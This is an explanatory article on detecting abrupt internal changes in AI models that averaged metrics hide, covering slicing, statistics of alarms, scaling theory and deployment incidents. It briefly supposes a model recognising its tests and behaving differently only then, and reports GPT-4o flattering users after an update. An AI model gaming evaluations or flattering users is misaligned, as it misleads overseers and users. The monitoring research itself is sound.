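# Detecting sudden internal changes in AI systems that aggregate metrics conceal

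## What counts as a sudden internal change

A trained AI system can abruptly reorganise its internal workings while the averages its developers watch hardly move. For example, it may start using a different mechanism for a task or processing one kind of input in a new way. Researchers try to detect such changes with methods from interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained models, and from change detection, the branch of statistics that identifies when a series of measurements began to behave differently. They do this largely for safety. A model that passed its tests last month may since have started using a different mechanism to handle some rare request, and a score averaged over thousands of requests is unlikely to reveal this. Most of what researchers know comes from small models and from training runs they examined afterwards.

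### Weights, activations and checkpoints

The system studied is usually a language model, which consists of a fixed set of computations and many adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights in small steps. At each step, the model receives a batch of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then computes the loss, which is higher when the model gave the actual next token a lower probability, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The software periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. After training, little remains except the checkpoints and the logged numbers, so researchers can't recover what happened between two checkpoints without repeating that part of the training.

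The loss and a benchmark score are both aggregate metrics, because each is one number that averages over many inputs. A slice is a subset of those inputs, such as a single topic or language, that is scored separately.

Commercial chatbots go through a further round of training, called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The company first fine-tunes the model on a broad set of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, the company scores them using several reward signals, and an update makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely.

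A trained model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, but its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as text passes through its layers, vary from input to input. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current chatbots, every token position has a running list of numbers that each layer adds to. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can measure one head's share separately. A component is anything whose contribution can be measured this way, such as a head, a layer, or a learned feature.

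Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for learned features as directions in the space of activations instead. To find a direction for refusal, they take the model's average activations on requests it declines and subtract its average activations on matched requests it accepts. Pushing the activations along that direction changes how readily the model refuses. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call something a feature only if it predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on how the model expresses that concept. They add that the direction may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal.

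### Regime change, drift, spike

A regime change is a shift from one lasting pattern of internal working or behaviour to another that is fast compared with the changes before and after it. Papers often call this a "phase transition" or "breakthrough". The physics term implies more than most of these papers show. Barez and colleagues deliberately use it loosely, for any qualitative shift in behaviour or representations, without assuming the shift is strictly discontinuous.

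Slow drift, a brief spike or a change in the inputs can be mistaken for a regime change. One month of chatbot answers includes examples of drift, a spike and a regime change. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) put the same questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. One task was to score 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5. For four of the five configurations, answers 25 days apart differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than answers one day apart, which is drift. Mistral's answers changed when its chat interface changed in the middle of the month, and they stayed changed, which is a regime change, at least in behaviour. Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral answers on five days in the week before its successor came out, which is a spike on the scale of a month.

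Every configuration's answers differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day, by 0.08 to 0.20 points, which is about as large as a month of drift. Vasilyev shuffled the items each day but kept the same order for both runs within a day, and considers the shuffling the most likely cause, so the difference probably did not come from the chatbots. Varying the inputs between measurements can therefore make an unchanged system appear to have changed noticeably.

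Training itself produces spikes, as the loss oscillates along some directions in weight space without improving overall. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) filters these out by discarding every direction along which the average loss ended higher than it began. The rule is crude, but some rule is necessary because "lasting" is undefined without a duration.

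### Sudden on which axis, at what interval

Whether a change looks sudden depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. Suppose an internal quantity climbs from 0 to 1 over 200 training steps. It appears to jump between one reading and the next if checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, but rises gradually over about twenty readings if they are 10 steps apart.

Kangaslahti and colleagues write the interval into their definition. For a measured quantity f and an interval Δ, their breakthrough starts at the time t that maximises

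(f(t + Δ) − f(t)) − (f(t) − f(t − Δ)),

that is, where the change over the coming interval exceeds the change over the past one by the most. Choose another Δ and the date can move. The formula also returns a date for any curve whatever, since even a gentle bend has a point of greatest acceleration, so by itself it dates a change without establishing that the change was sudden. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) ties its count to an interval too. It counts reorganisations in image classifiers by how much the separation between classes changes from one epoch (a full pass through the training data) to the next. A reorganisation that came and went within an epoch would leave no trace in that count.

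A logarithmic axis can also make a gradual change look sudden. It gives steps 10,000 to 100,000 the same width as steps 10 to 100, so a long climb late in training looks steep. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, object that most earlier work shows transitions only after this kind of rescaling. They report a transition visible on a linear axis, though in a model with only 3.6 million weights.

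Researchers look for sudden changes along three axes. Training steps have the most detailed record because some public model families include their intermediate checkpoints.

Successive released versions form a much coarser series. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) tracked how versions of Anthropic's Claude handled software tests embedded in code. Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 dropped every test from a piece of Rust code, while Opus 4.6 kept all 28. In the smaller Haiku line, version 3 preserved every embedded Python test, version 3.5 removed them all, and version 4.5 preserved them all again, so a firm that upgraded directly from version 3 to 4.5 would not have seen the change.

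Outsiders may not know when a developer has changed a deployed model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that the behaviour of OpenAI's models, accessed through the same programming interface, changed dramatically between mid-August and early October. *Silent Updates* (2026) argues that such changes complicate oversight because the model described in compliance documents may not be the one customers are using.

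Within one long conversation or task, the weights stay fixed and only the activations can change, but they can change fast. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. They then replayed a ready-made conversation about machine consciousness to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and applied the probe at each turn. The separation roughly held for basic science questions, but for questions such as whether the model has subjective experiences, it inverted within a few turns, so that answers previously classed as factual fell on the non-factual side. Accuracy dropped from 99% to 95% on the general questions and from 86.4% to 36.4% on those about consciousness.

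Whether that is a regime change again depends on how long it lasts. In a script where two copies of a model argue for and against their own consciousness, the reading swung back and forth with each speaker. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-playing rather than a change in what the model "knows". They also found much weaker shifts after plainly fictional stories, and little change in a smaller 4B version of Gemma.

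Movement along this axis can also be slower. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked activations over 100 conversations per subject and found that models drifted away from the usual assistant persona in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, but only slightly in coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) found persona drift in coding in 17 of 23 models. These results need not conflict, because *ContextEcho* used long sessions in which the model worked as an agent, and it scored answers, while *The Assistant Axis* projected activations onto the axis. *ContextEcho* also found that compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a session to save room, did not reliably reset the drift.

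### Inside and outside

A model's internals and its behaviour can change at different times and at different rates, as Barez and colleagues stress. Each change can be sudden or gradual, which gives four combinations.

- Abrupt inside, abrupt outside: induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by looking back at its earlier occurrence, form in a narrow window of training, and the model's use of long contexts improves sharply in the same window.
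- Gradual inside, abrupt outside: in grokking, a network that memorised its training examples long ago suddenly succeeds on new ones, after the mechanism responsible has been growing for much of the wait.
- Abrupt inside, gradual outside: the share of the loss that belongs to one direction in weight space can break sharply during a stretch where, as Kangaslahti and colleagues show, the overall loss curve is flat.
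- Gradual inside, gradual outside: as the share of harmful advice in its fine-tuning data rises, Llama 3.1 8B shifts in its activations and its answers together, as Kaplan found in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

The flat-loss example is the weakest of these, because a loss split by direction in weight space is partly an internal measurement and partly a behavioural one.

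In the second half of Kaplan's experiment, the same weights fall under two of the headings, depending on whether the model reasons before it answers. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of the other model, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step, on medical advice with a harmful share that ranged from none to all, so the axis here is dose rather than time. The internal readings moved steadily with the dose. With reasoning on, the answers were indistinguishable from those of a copy trained on correct advice up to a mix that was three-quarters harmful, and changed only at 90%. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the answers shifted steadily with the dose, in close agreement with the internal readings.

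Whether the behaviour looked abrupt or gradual depended on a setting that operators routinely change to save money. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler still seemed to hide about half as much of the shift as real reasoning did, though Kaplan is less certain of that estimate. The study covers two small models and deliberately induced harm.

A gradual cause can have a sudden effect. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) represents a model's choice between two concepts, such as two personas, as the log odds between them. Examples in the context and artificial pushes on the activations both add to the log odds, and the model's behaviour switches to the other concept when the total crosses zero. The predicted crossover points correlated at 0.97 with the observed ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly interprets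 the visible jump in grokking as a delayed readout of slow internal change.

Behaviour can also stay the same while the components behind it change, so a steady benchmark score doesn't prove that nothing has changed inside the model. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that different components can take over an algorithm during training while the algorithm itself persists. Behaviour can also change suddenly even when no single component does. In controlled experiments, many attention heads gradually took on induction-like behaviour, and their summed contributions produced the sharp transition.

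### The monitor's task

Anyone who wants to catch such changes must first choose which components to read, which slices to score, and which fixed set of test inputs to use. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends starting from the visible event and then tracking the hidden variables behind it. This is good advice for explaining a jump in behaviour, but it doesn't help with a change that an average conceals, because there is no visible event to start from.

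The analyst then takes the measurement the same way at every checkpoint, release or turn. In a finished run, the analyst has readings from both sides of the change and can locate the change point, the moment when the statistical behaviour of the series shifts. In a live run, only past readings are available for deciding when to raise an alarm. Waiting for more readings lengthens the detection delay, which is the time between the change and the alarm. Raising the alarm sooner increases the false-alarm rate, which is the share of runs or periods without a change that set off an alarm.

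An alarm then needs to be checked. Kaplan measures how much apparent change is noise by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. A jump may also come from the way a metric converts smooth improvement into a score. Researchers have disputed for years whether this explains sudden abilities.

The last step is to act, and Barez and colleagues want the acceptable range and the response to a breach set in advance. The response might be to return to an earlier checkpoint or change the mix of training data, then evaluate the model again. They know of no published system that runs this whole loop at scale.

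OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT‑4o shows what can happen when the early steps are missing, although the company's account covers only behaviour. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and its other evaluations and a trial with a small number of users generally looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not decided beforehand how much weight to give such remarks, and it launched the update. Within days it changed the model's system prompt and then restored the previous version, a rollback that took around 24 hours. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on such qualitative signals even when user trials look good.

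## Why an average can stay level while a part jumps

A benchmark score, a safety score and a training loss are all weighted sums, and a little arithmetic shows how much they can hide. Suppose a test set falls into m slices. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in slice i, and sᵢ the model's score on that slice. The overall score is

A = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₘsₘ.

If the shares stay fixed while the slice scores shift by d₁, d₂ and so on, the overall score shifts by

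ΔA = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₘdₘ.

A large jump somewhere in the system can leave ΔA close to zero, or at least unremarkable, in four ways.

The simplest reason is dilution. When only one slice changes, the average changes by pd, where p is the slice's share of the inputs and d is the change in its score. A slice with 1% of the inputs can therefore lose 50 points while the average loses half a point. A large enough test set would reveal that half-point drop, because random error shrinks as the number of inputs grows.

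Collecting more data doesn't stop a gain in one slice of the inputs from cancelling a drop in another. If a slice with 5% of the inputs drops by 20 points while another with 20% gains 5, they change the average by −1 and +1 points, so it stays level. Something similar seems to happen during ordinary training. Kangaslahti and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the loss on individual examples moved against the steadily falling average, with different examples oscillating along different directions in weight space. They suspect that skills useful for different parts of the data are competing. In live traffic, each slice's share of the inputs also changes, so a shift towards easier requests can hide a drop in one slice.

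If hundreds of slices each improve abruptly but at different times, each jump changes the average only slightly, and the average appears to improve smoothly. A monitor that looks for departures from the trend will find none, because the jumps make up the trend. Averaging over several training runs similarly blurs a jump that happens at a different training step in each run.

Lastly, an internal change may not have affected the output yet. Every dᵢ is then zero, so slicing the test set more finely doesn't help. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (Naidu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports features of this kind, which formed in small transformers before the loss fell. Every slice would also stay level if a model recognised its tests and kept its old behaviour only during them.

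### One category in a hundred

Suppose a developer tests a model on 2,000 safety prompts, divided equally into 100 categories, and the model gives harmful answers to 1% of the prompts in each. An update then raises the rate in one category to 30%. Because that category contains only 1% of the prompts, the 29-point increase raises the average by just 0.29 points, from 1.00% to 1.29%. The developer should expect about 26 harmful answers instead of 20.

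But the count also varies by chance. If the prompts are independent, its standard deviation for the unchanged model is about 4.4, so the extra six or so answers are little more than one standard deviation. To keep false alarms to 5%, a test on the total can flag a change only when there are at least 29 harmful answers. The unchanged model produces at least that many in 3.4% of runs (a threshold of 28 would raise this to 5.2%). The changed model reaches 29 in only 28% of runs, so the developer misses the jump about seven times in ten.

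Now suppose the developer tests every category separately. A hundred tests at the 5% level could produce as many as five false alarms per run, so the developer applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests. Each category may then raise a false alarm in at most 0.05% of runs. An unchanged category gives three or more harmful answers out of 20 in 0.10% of runs, which is too often, and four or more in 0.004%, so the developer sets the alarm at four. The changed category gives six on average and reaches four in 89% of runs. Because counts are whole numbers, this threshold is stricter than it needs to be, and the false-alarm rate across all 100 tests is 0.4%, well below the permitted 5%.

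If the average for a fraction p of the n prompts jumps by d, and the standard deviation is σ per prompt, the jump is d√(pn)/σ standard errors within that slice but only pd√n/σ in the total, which is √p times as large. Here √p is one tenth. The developer would need roughly 11,000 prompts to detect the jump nine times in ten from the total alone.

Splitting loses, however, when the change is small and everywhere. The table gives the chance of an alarm for several changes.

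| Change in the model | Alarm on the total (29 or more) | Alarm on any category (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| One category rises to 30% | 28% | 89% |
| Every category rises to 1.29% | 29% | 1% |
| Every category rises to 2% | 97% | 6% |
| 20 prompts, one in each of 20 categories, rise to 30% | 28% | 1% |

If the model becomes twice as likely to give a harmful answer in every category, the test on the total almost always sets off an alarm. The category tests almost never do, because no single category has enough prompts to distinguish a 1% rate of harmful answers from a 2% rate.

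In the bottom row, the same number of prompts jump by the same amount as in the second row, but they are spread across the categories. This could happen if the developer sorted the prompts by topic and the update affected only those in one language. The category tests are then nearly worthless, and worse than not splitting the prompts at all. Splitting therefore helps only someone who has guessed roughly where the change will fall or has a method for finding the groups from the data.

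Running both tests gives a combined false-alarm rate of at most 3.8%, still under 5%. Together they still detect a general doubling 97% of the time and a jump in one category nine times in ten, but they remain weak at detecting the scattered jump.

In real test sets, categories have different baseline rates, which the developer has to estimate. Prompts within a category also often resemble each other, so harmful answers come in clumps and an alarm set at four would go off more often than the calculation suggests. The calculation also covers only one comparison between two versions. Repeating a hundred tests at every checkpoint multiplies the false alarms, and using stricter thresholds to limit them delays detection.

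### Many jumps, one smooth curve

The standard account of staggered jumps began as an explanation of scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's loss falls as a power law when developers add parameters, data or training steps. The loss curves are smooth and predictable, yet particular abilities often seem to appear suddenly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that the smooth curve is an average over many small jumps, which would explain both observations.

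Their model rests on three hypotheses. What a network learns comes in indivisible pieces called quanta, such as a fact or a simple algorithm, and the network has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so a well-trained network acquires them in order of usefulness. And the frequency with which prediction calls on them follows a power law, so that the k-th quantum matters for a share of tokens

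p_k ∝ k^−(α+1), with α > 0.

Suppose for simplicity that each token depends on one quantum, and that learning it lowers the loss on that token from b to a. After the first n quanta, the average loss is a plus whatever the missing quanta still cost:

L_n = a + (b − a)(p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …).

The sum of the missing shares shrinks approximately as n^−α, so the excess loss L_n − a follows a power law in n, even though each underlying change is all-or-nothing.

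Michaud and colleagues relate n to quantities a developer controls by adding an assumption about what limits learning. If each quantum takes up a fixed number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the parameter count N, and the excess loss falls as N^−α. If the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, n grows as S^(1/(α+1)) over S training steps, and the excess loss falls as S^−(α/(α+1)).

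The jumps also get harder to see as training goes on. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) derives this for a simplified network that learns its skills strictly in stages. The k-th skill removes a fraction α/k of the remaining loss, and the next one arrives after training time grows by a fraction (α + 1)/k. With α = 0.4, the tenth skill removes 4% of the remaining loss, and the eleventh follows after 14% more training. The hundredth skill removes only 0.4%, and the next follows after 1.4% more training. On the logarithmic axes that researchers use for scaling curves, late jumps are therefore small and close together.

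Michaud and colleagues built a toy dataset for which they knew all of this was true. In each of its 500 subtasks, a network had to report whether the number of ones among three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. Each subtask used its own three bits, and extra input bits indicated which subtask applied. Subtask frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each subtask plateaued and then dropped, the drops came at different times, and the loss over all 500 decreased smoothly.

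Under this model, a jump can still show up in the average if the quantum is needed for a large share of tokens, or if several quanta that serve the same task are close together in the order. Induction heads are plausibly an example of the first case, since repeated sequences are common in text. Their formation is one of the few transitions that researchers could see without splitting the loss.

### Do language models learn in steps?

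A toy dataset built from separate subtasks can only show that the mechanism is possible. For language models, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million individual tokens across Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI, using models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest this is because those tokens depend on several quanta, and they call such tokens polygenic, after traits that depend on many genes.

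This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any gradual curve can be explained as the sum of many small jumps. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They also trained only one model of each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

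A second check roughly matched the prediction. Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens that seemed to rely on the same skill and compared the groups' sizes. Their measured scaling exponent of 0.083 implies that size should fall with rank at a slope of −1.08. They found a slope of −1.24 and estimated the method's uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

Later evidence supports staggered jumps more directly because it follows individual tokens through training rather than comparing finished models. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) divided a training run into ten intervals and showed five tokens from each whose loss dropped from one level to a lower one within a limited stretch of training. These drops came at widely different stages, while the aggregate loss stayed smooth. But the fifty tokens were chosen from a million trajectories for their strong signal, so they are better evidence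 that such tokens exist throughout training than that most tokens behave this way.

A smooth learning curve is almost no evidence of how a system learns internally. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) points out that step-like learning of single features can add up to any learning curve that only decreases, so fitting the observed curve is weak support for a theory of steps. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) finds three distinct mechanisms that produce curves of indistinguishable shape, and concludes that we can't judge a learner's internal structure from the shape of its curve.

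Other explanations of the power law don't involve quanta. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) attributes the decline in loss over training time to softmax, the operation that turns a model's final scores into probabilities. When the correct distribution is sharply peaked, softmax shrinks the gradients in a way that makes the loss fall as time to the power of −1/3, whatever skills are involved. The paper finds that loss data from Pythia and DeepMind's Chinchilla models agree well with its formulas.

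Other rival explanations start from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the quanta-like picture holds when superposition is weak. The loss is then the combined frequency of the features the model has no room for, and it follows a power law in model size only if the feature frequencies also follow a power law. Under strong superposition, the loss comes close to a power law whatever the frequencies. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide over training time in small networks trained to imitate another network. The networks learned features one after another without superposition, but with it the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to training time, up to ten times faster than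 in sequential learning. They suggest that this may carry over to production language models. If it does, a sequence of separate jumps would be a poor description of how those models learn.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives from first principles the power-law distribution of subtasks that Michaud and colleagues had assumed. Its model suggests, however, that networks learn the quanta gradually and in parallel.

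Even researchers who accept discrete skills object that the quantization model treats them as independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) argues that this ignores how skills build on each other. The independence assumption may also explain an error in the model's predictions. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model predicts the scaling exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The paper offers a "Domino" model, in which skills are learned one after another and the two exponents are equal. Equal exponents seem closer to published results, though the paper doesn't claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling either.

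Someone monitoring a model does not need to settle most of the dispute between these accounts. They all produce a smooth average, so a smooth average cannot rule out a jump in a particular slice, and only the slice's own curve can reveal one. The dispute matters more for interpreting a jump. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) warns that a sudden transition on a task cannot show whether the model gained one new reusable computation or several partial ones that happened to arrive together. If skills depend on each other, one internal change may also set off jumps in several slices, and counting alarms would then overstate how much has changed.

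### Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two developers, one of them Anthropic, have reported failures in deployed chatbots that fit the weighted-sum explanation. The reports describe changes in behaviour and include no measurements of the models' internals, and Anthropic traced its incidents to the software around the model. The reports therefore can't show whether any mechanism inside a model had reorganised.

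Sycophancy jumped in an OpenAI update to GPT‑4o but had no weight in the launch evaluations. OpenAI tested mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, among other things, and the safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users. A small user trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns, all of which flattery can improve. OpenAI says that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers, so the sycophancy may well have helped the update to pass.

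The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025. By Sunday, the problem was clear from early usage and user feedback.

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025 and that Anthropic took much longer to find. From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. Even if all of those requests had got useless answers, the average over all Sonnet 4 traffic would have dropped by only 0.8 points, and the damage per request was presumably much smaller than that. On 29 August, a routine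 load-balancing change misrouted more requests, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%, so p in the weighted sum had grown twentyfold, while d need not have changed.

The harm was unevenly spread. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in that period had at least one message misrouted. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. Scoring each server type separately might have exposed the fault early, if quality differed between the two types as much as the complaints suggest.

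Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. The other came from a compiler bug that sometimes made the system drop the most probable next token, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The three faults affected different platforms at different rates, so the degradation looked random and inconsistent from the complaints.

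Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and trial deployments to small groups. It says its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. It also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Users complained from early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't tell the complaints from ordinary variation. It began investigating only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its privacy rules slowed the work further because engineers couldn't freely read the conversations where problems had occurred. The company has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions of the system from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live service.

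Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a similar problem to three product changes. On 4 March 2026, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Each change affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, and together they looked like a vague general decline.

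Neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the complaints at first. The deletion bug had passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use, and it occurred only in stale sessions, which ordinary testing rarely covers. The instruction to be brief had shown no visible regression in several weeks of testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations.

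InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, an outsider, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had moved from researching first towards editing first, with less reasoning. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms match closely. When a model still finishes most of its tasks, counting the steps it takes can show a change in behaviour that a pass rate would miss.

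OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a clear example of dilution. Starting with GPT‑5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often, but no evaluation score fell and no training metric spiked. When OpenAI eventually split its traffic by the personality users had selected, the "Nerdy" setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions. That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the traffic.

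The split led OpenAI to the cause, a reward signal for the Nerdy style that favoured answers with creatures in them, but the problem extended beyond that style. As mentions rose during training under the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it, from a much lower level. The habit also grew over several model generations, which makes it closer to drift than to a regime change. OpenAI had first counted uses of "goblin" in November 2025, while investigating complaints that the model was overfamiliar, and only because a safety researcher had noticed a few mentions and asked to include the word. By then its use had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT‑5.1, but mentions were still rare enough that nobody found the increase especially alarming.

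## Splitting the loss by skill, by example and by direction of training

OpenAI traced the goblins by splitting its traffic according to a setting it already recorded. An analyst can split a model's loss in the same way, or more finely, by single examples and single directions in weight space. Each finer split takes more computation and produces more curves that may, by chance, appear to jump.

### Slices and skills chosen in advance

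Barez and colleagues call the undivided loss curve the crudest instrument, since most transitions are too small to cause a visible bump in it.

Tracking each known category separately takes almost no extra computation, because the analyst only has to keep subtotals. When the categories are right, it can reveal much sharper transitions than the average shows. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* reports an example from a network trained on 64 small logic tasks, a setup much like the toy dataset with 500 subtasks. The transition in the weighted average was 22.6 times as broad as the one in the median task.

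Even a correctly chosen task can contain more than one jump. In another experiment from the same paper, each task combined a private bit, computed for that task alone, with a bit shared by all 32 tasks. The answer was 0 only if both bits were 1. A network that has learned only the private bit can give the right answer whenever that bit is 0 but has to guess whenever it is 1, so its loss averages half a bit. The loss on one task levelled off near half a bit, then fell sharply when the network learned the shared bit.

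Slicing the loss also requires a label on every input. No label can isolate a skill used in all kinds of text, such as using earlier parts of a document, so researchers build a metric for it instead. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined the in-context learning score as the model's average loss on the 500th token of a text minus its average loss on the 50th. The score is negative when the model predicts the later token better, and they report its magnitude.

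The losses on the 50th and 500th tokens both depend mainly on skills that have little to do with long contexts, such as vocabulary and grammar. If training lowers both losses by 0.3, the gap between them stays the same. The gap widens when the model learns to use the preceding text, because the loss on the 500th token then falls further than the loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the gap grew from under 0.15 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms) to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the same period in which induction heads formed. At a gap of 0.4 nats, the probability the model gives the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

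Olsson and colleagues say their choice of the two positions was somewhat arbitrary. By the 50th token, a text's language and type are usually clear, and the 500th was near the end of a 512-token context. Other positions gave similar results. The evidence that the change was abrupt is better for small models, which they saved 200 times during training. They saved the large ones, of up to 13 billion parameters, only about 15 times, at intervals that doubled. A window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is one doubling, so the large models could have changed gradually throughout it.

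After the jump, the score stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training, and it was almost the same for a two-layer model as for the one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicts better everywhere, but most of its advantage arises within the first ten tokens, so the subtraction removes it. Because the metric is so selective, it is poor at detecting changes other than the one it was built for. Olsson and colleagues warn that the mechanisms behind in-context learning may keep changing while the score is constant. The loss on the 50th token continues to improve, and beating a better baseline by the same 0.4 nats is probably harder, so the model may need additional mechanisms to keep the score steady.

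### One curve per example

To use a metric for one skill, researchers must guess in advance which skill will change. Tracking the loss on individual tokens requires no such guess, and it can reveal changes that cancel out even within a single paragraph. Olsson and colleagues compared predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after the jump in the in-context learning score. The model became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", which had already appeared several times. It became worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and the model now predicted that the pattern would continue.

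To see many such changes at once, they recorded the loss on 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, at every saved checkpoint. They reduced each checkpoint's list of 10,000 losses to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of tokens that account for most of the variation between checkpoints. Plotted in these two dimensions, the path of training turned sharply in the window where in-context learning improved, except in one-layer models, which never acquire much of it. Two dimensions capture only the largest movements, so a change confined to a few dozen of the tokens would hardly alter the path.

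Clustering tokens makes changes in smaller groups visible. Kangaslahti and colleagues group tokens by the shape of their loss curves, on the assumption that tokens whose losses change together depend on the same skill. They use HDBSCAN, an algorithm that forms clusters where many curves lie close together and leaves out the rest as outliers. The user sets a minimum cluster size instead of the number of clusters. The method takes little compute, since it needs only a pass over the test inputs at each checkpoint, but it can miss skills that affect few tokens. In an experiment with 5,000 tokens, they set the minimum at 150, so a skill that mattered for only 100 tokens could not have formed its own cluster.

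Polygenic tokens are another problem, because their loss may drop several times but the algorithm can put each token in only one cluster. If the model learns two skills at about the same time, their tokens end up in the same cluster. To separate the skills, the analyst has to split the loss on a single token by looking at how the weights moved.

### Crediting changes to the weights

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, divide each change in the loss among the model's weights, a method they call loss change allocation. For a small training step, the loss changes by approximately

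g₁Δ₁ + g₂Δ₂ + … + g_KΔ_K,

where Δᵢ is how far weight i moved and gᵢ is the slope of the loss along that weight. Each product is that weight's share. If one weight moves by 0.1 where the slope is −2, its share is −0.2, an improvement. A weight that moves by 0.5 where the slope is zero gets no credit at all. The shares are signed, have the same units as the loss, and add up to the total change, at least approximately.

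The approximation fails when the slope changes during the step. Lan and colleagues therefore average the slopes at the start, middle and end of the step, counting the middle four times. If the shares don't add up to within 0.001 of the true change, they divide the step in half and repeat as needed. They compute the slopes over the entire training set at every step, which makes the method much slower than training and practical only for small and medium-sized networks.

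The shares show that much of the weights' effect on the loss cancels out, even as the total loss falls. In image classifiers, barely more than half of the weights reduced the loss at any given step (50.7% in one residual network), and most weights alternated between lowering and raising it. The curve for a single weight is therefore very noisy, and the weight need not correspond to anything the model has learned. Whole layers sometimes cancelled too. In that residual network, the first and last layers raised the loss when summed over all of training, consistently across ten runs, while every other layer lowered it.

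### POLCA: one curve per example and direction

Kangaslahti and colleagues replace single weights with directions that combine many weights, and they allocate the loss on each example separately. They call this method Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA).

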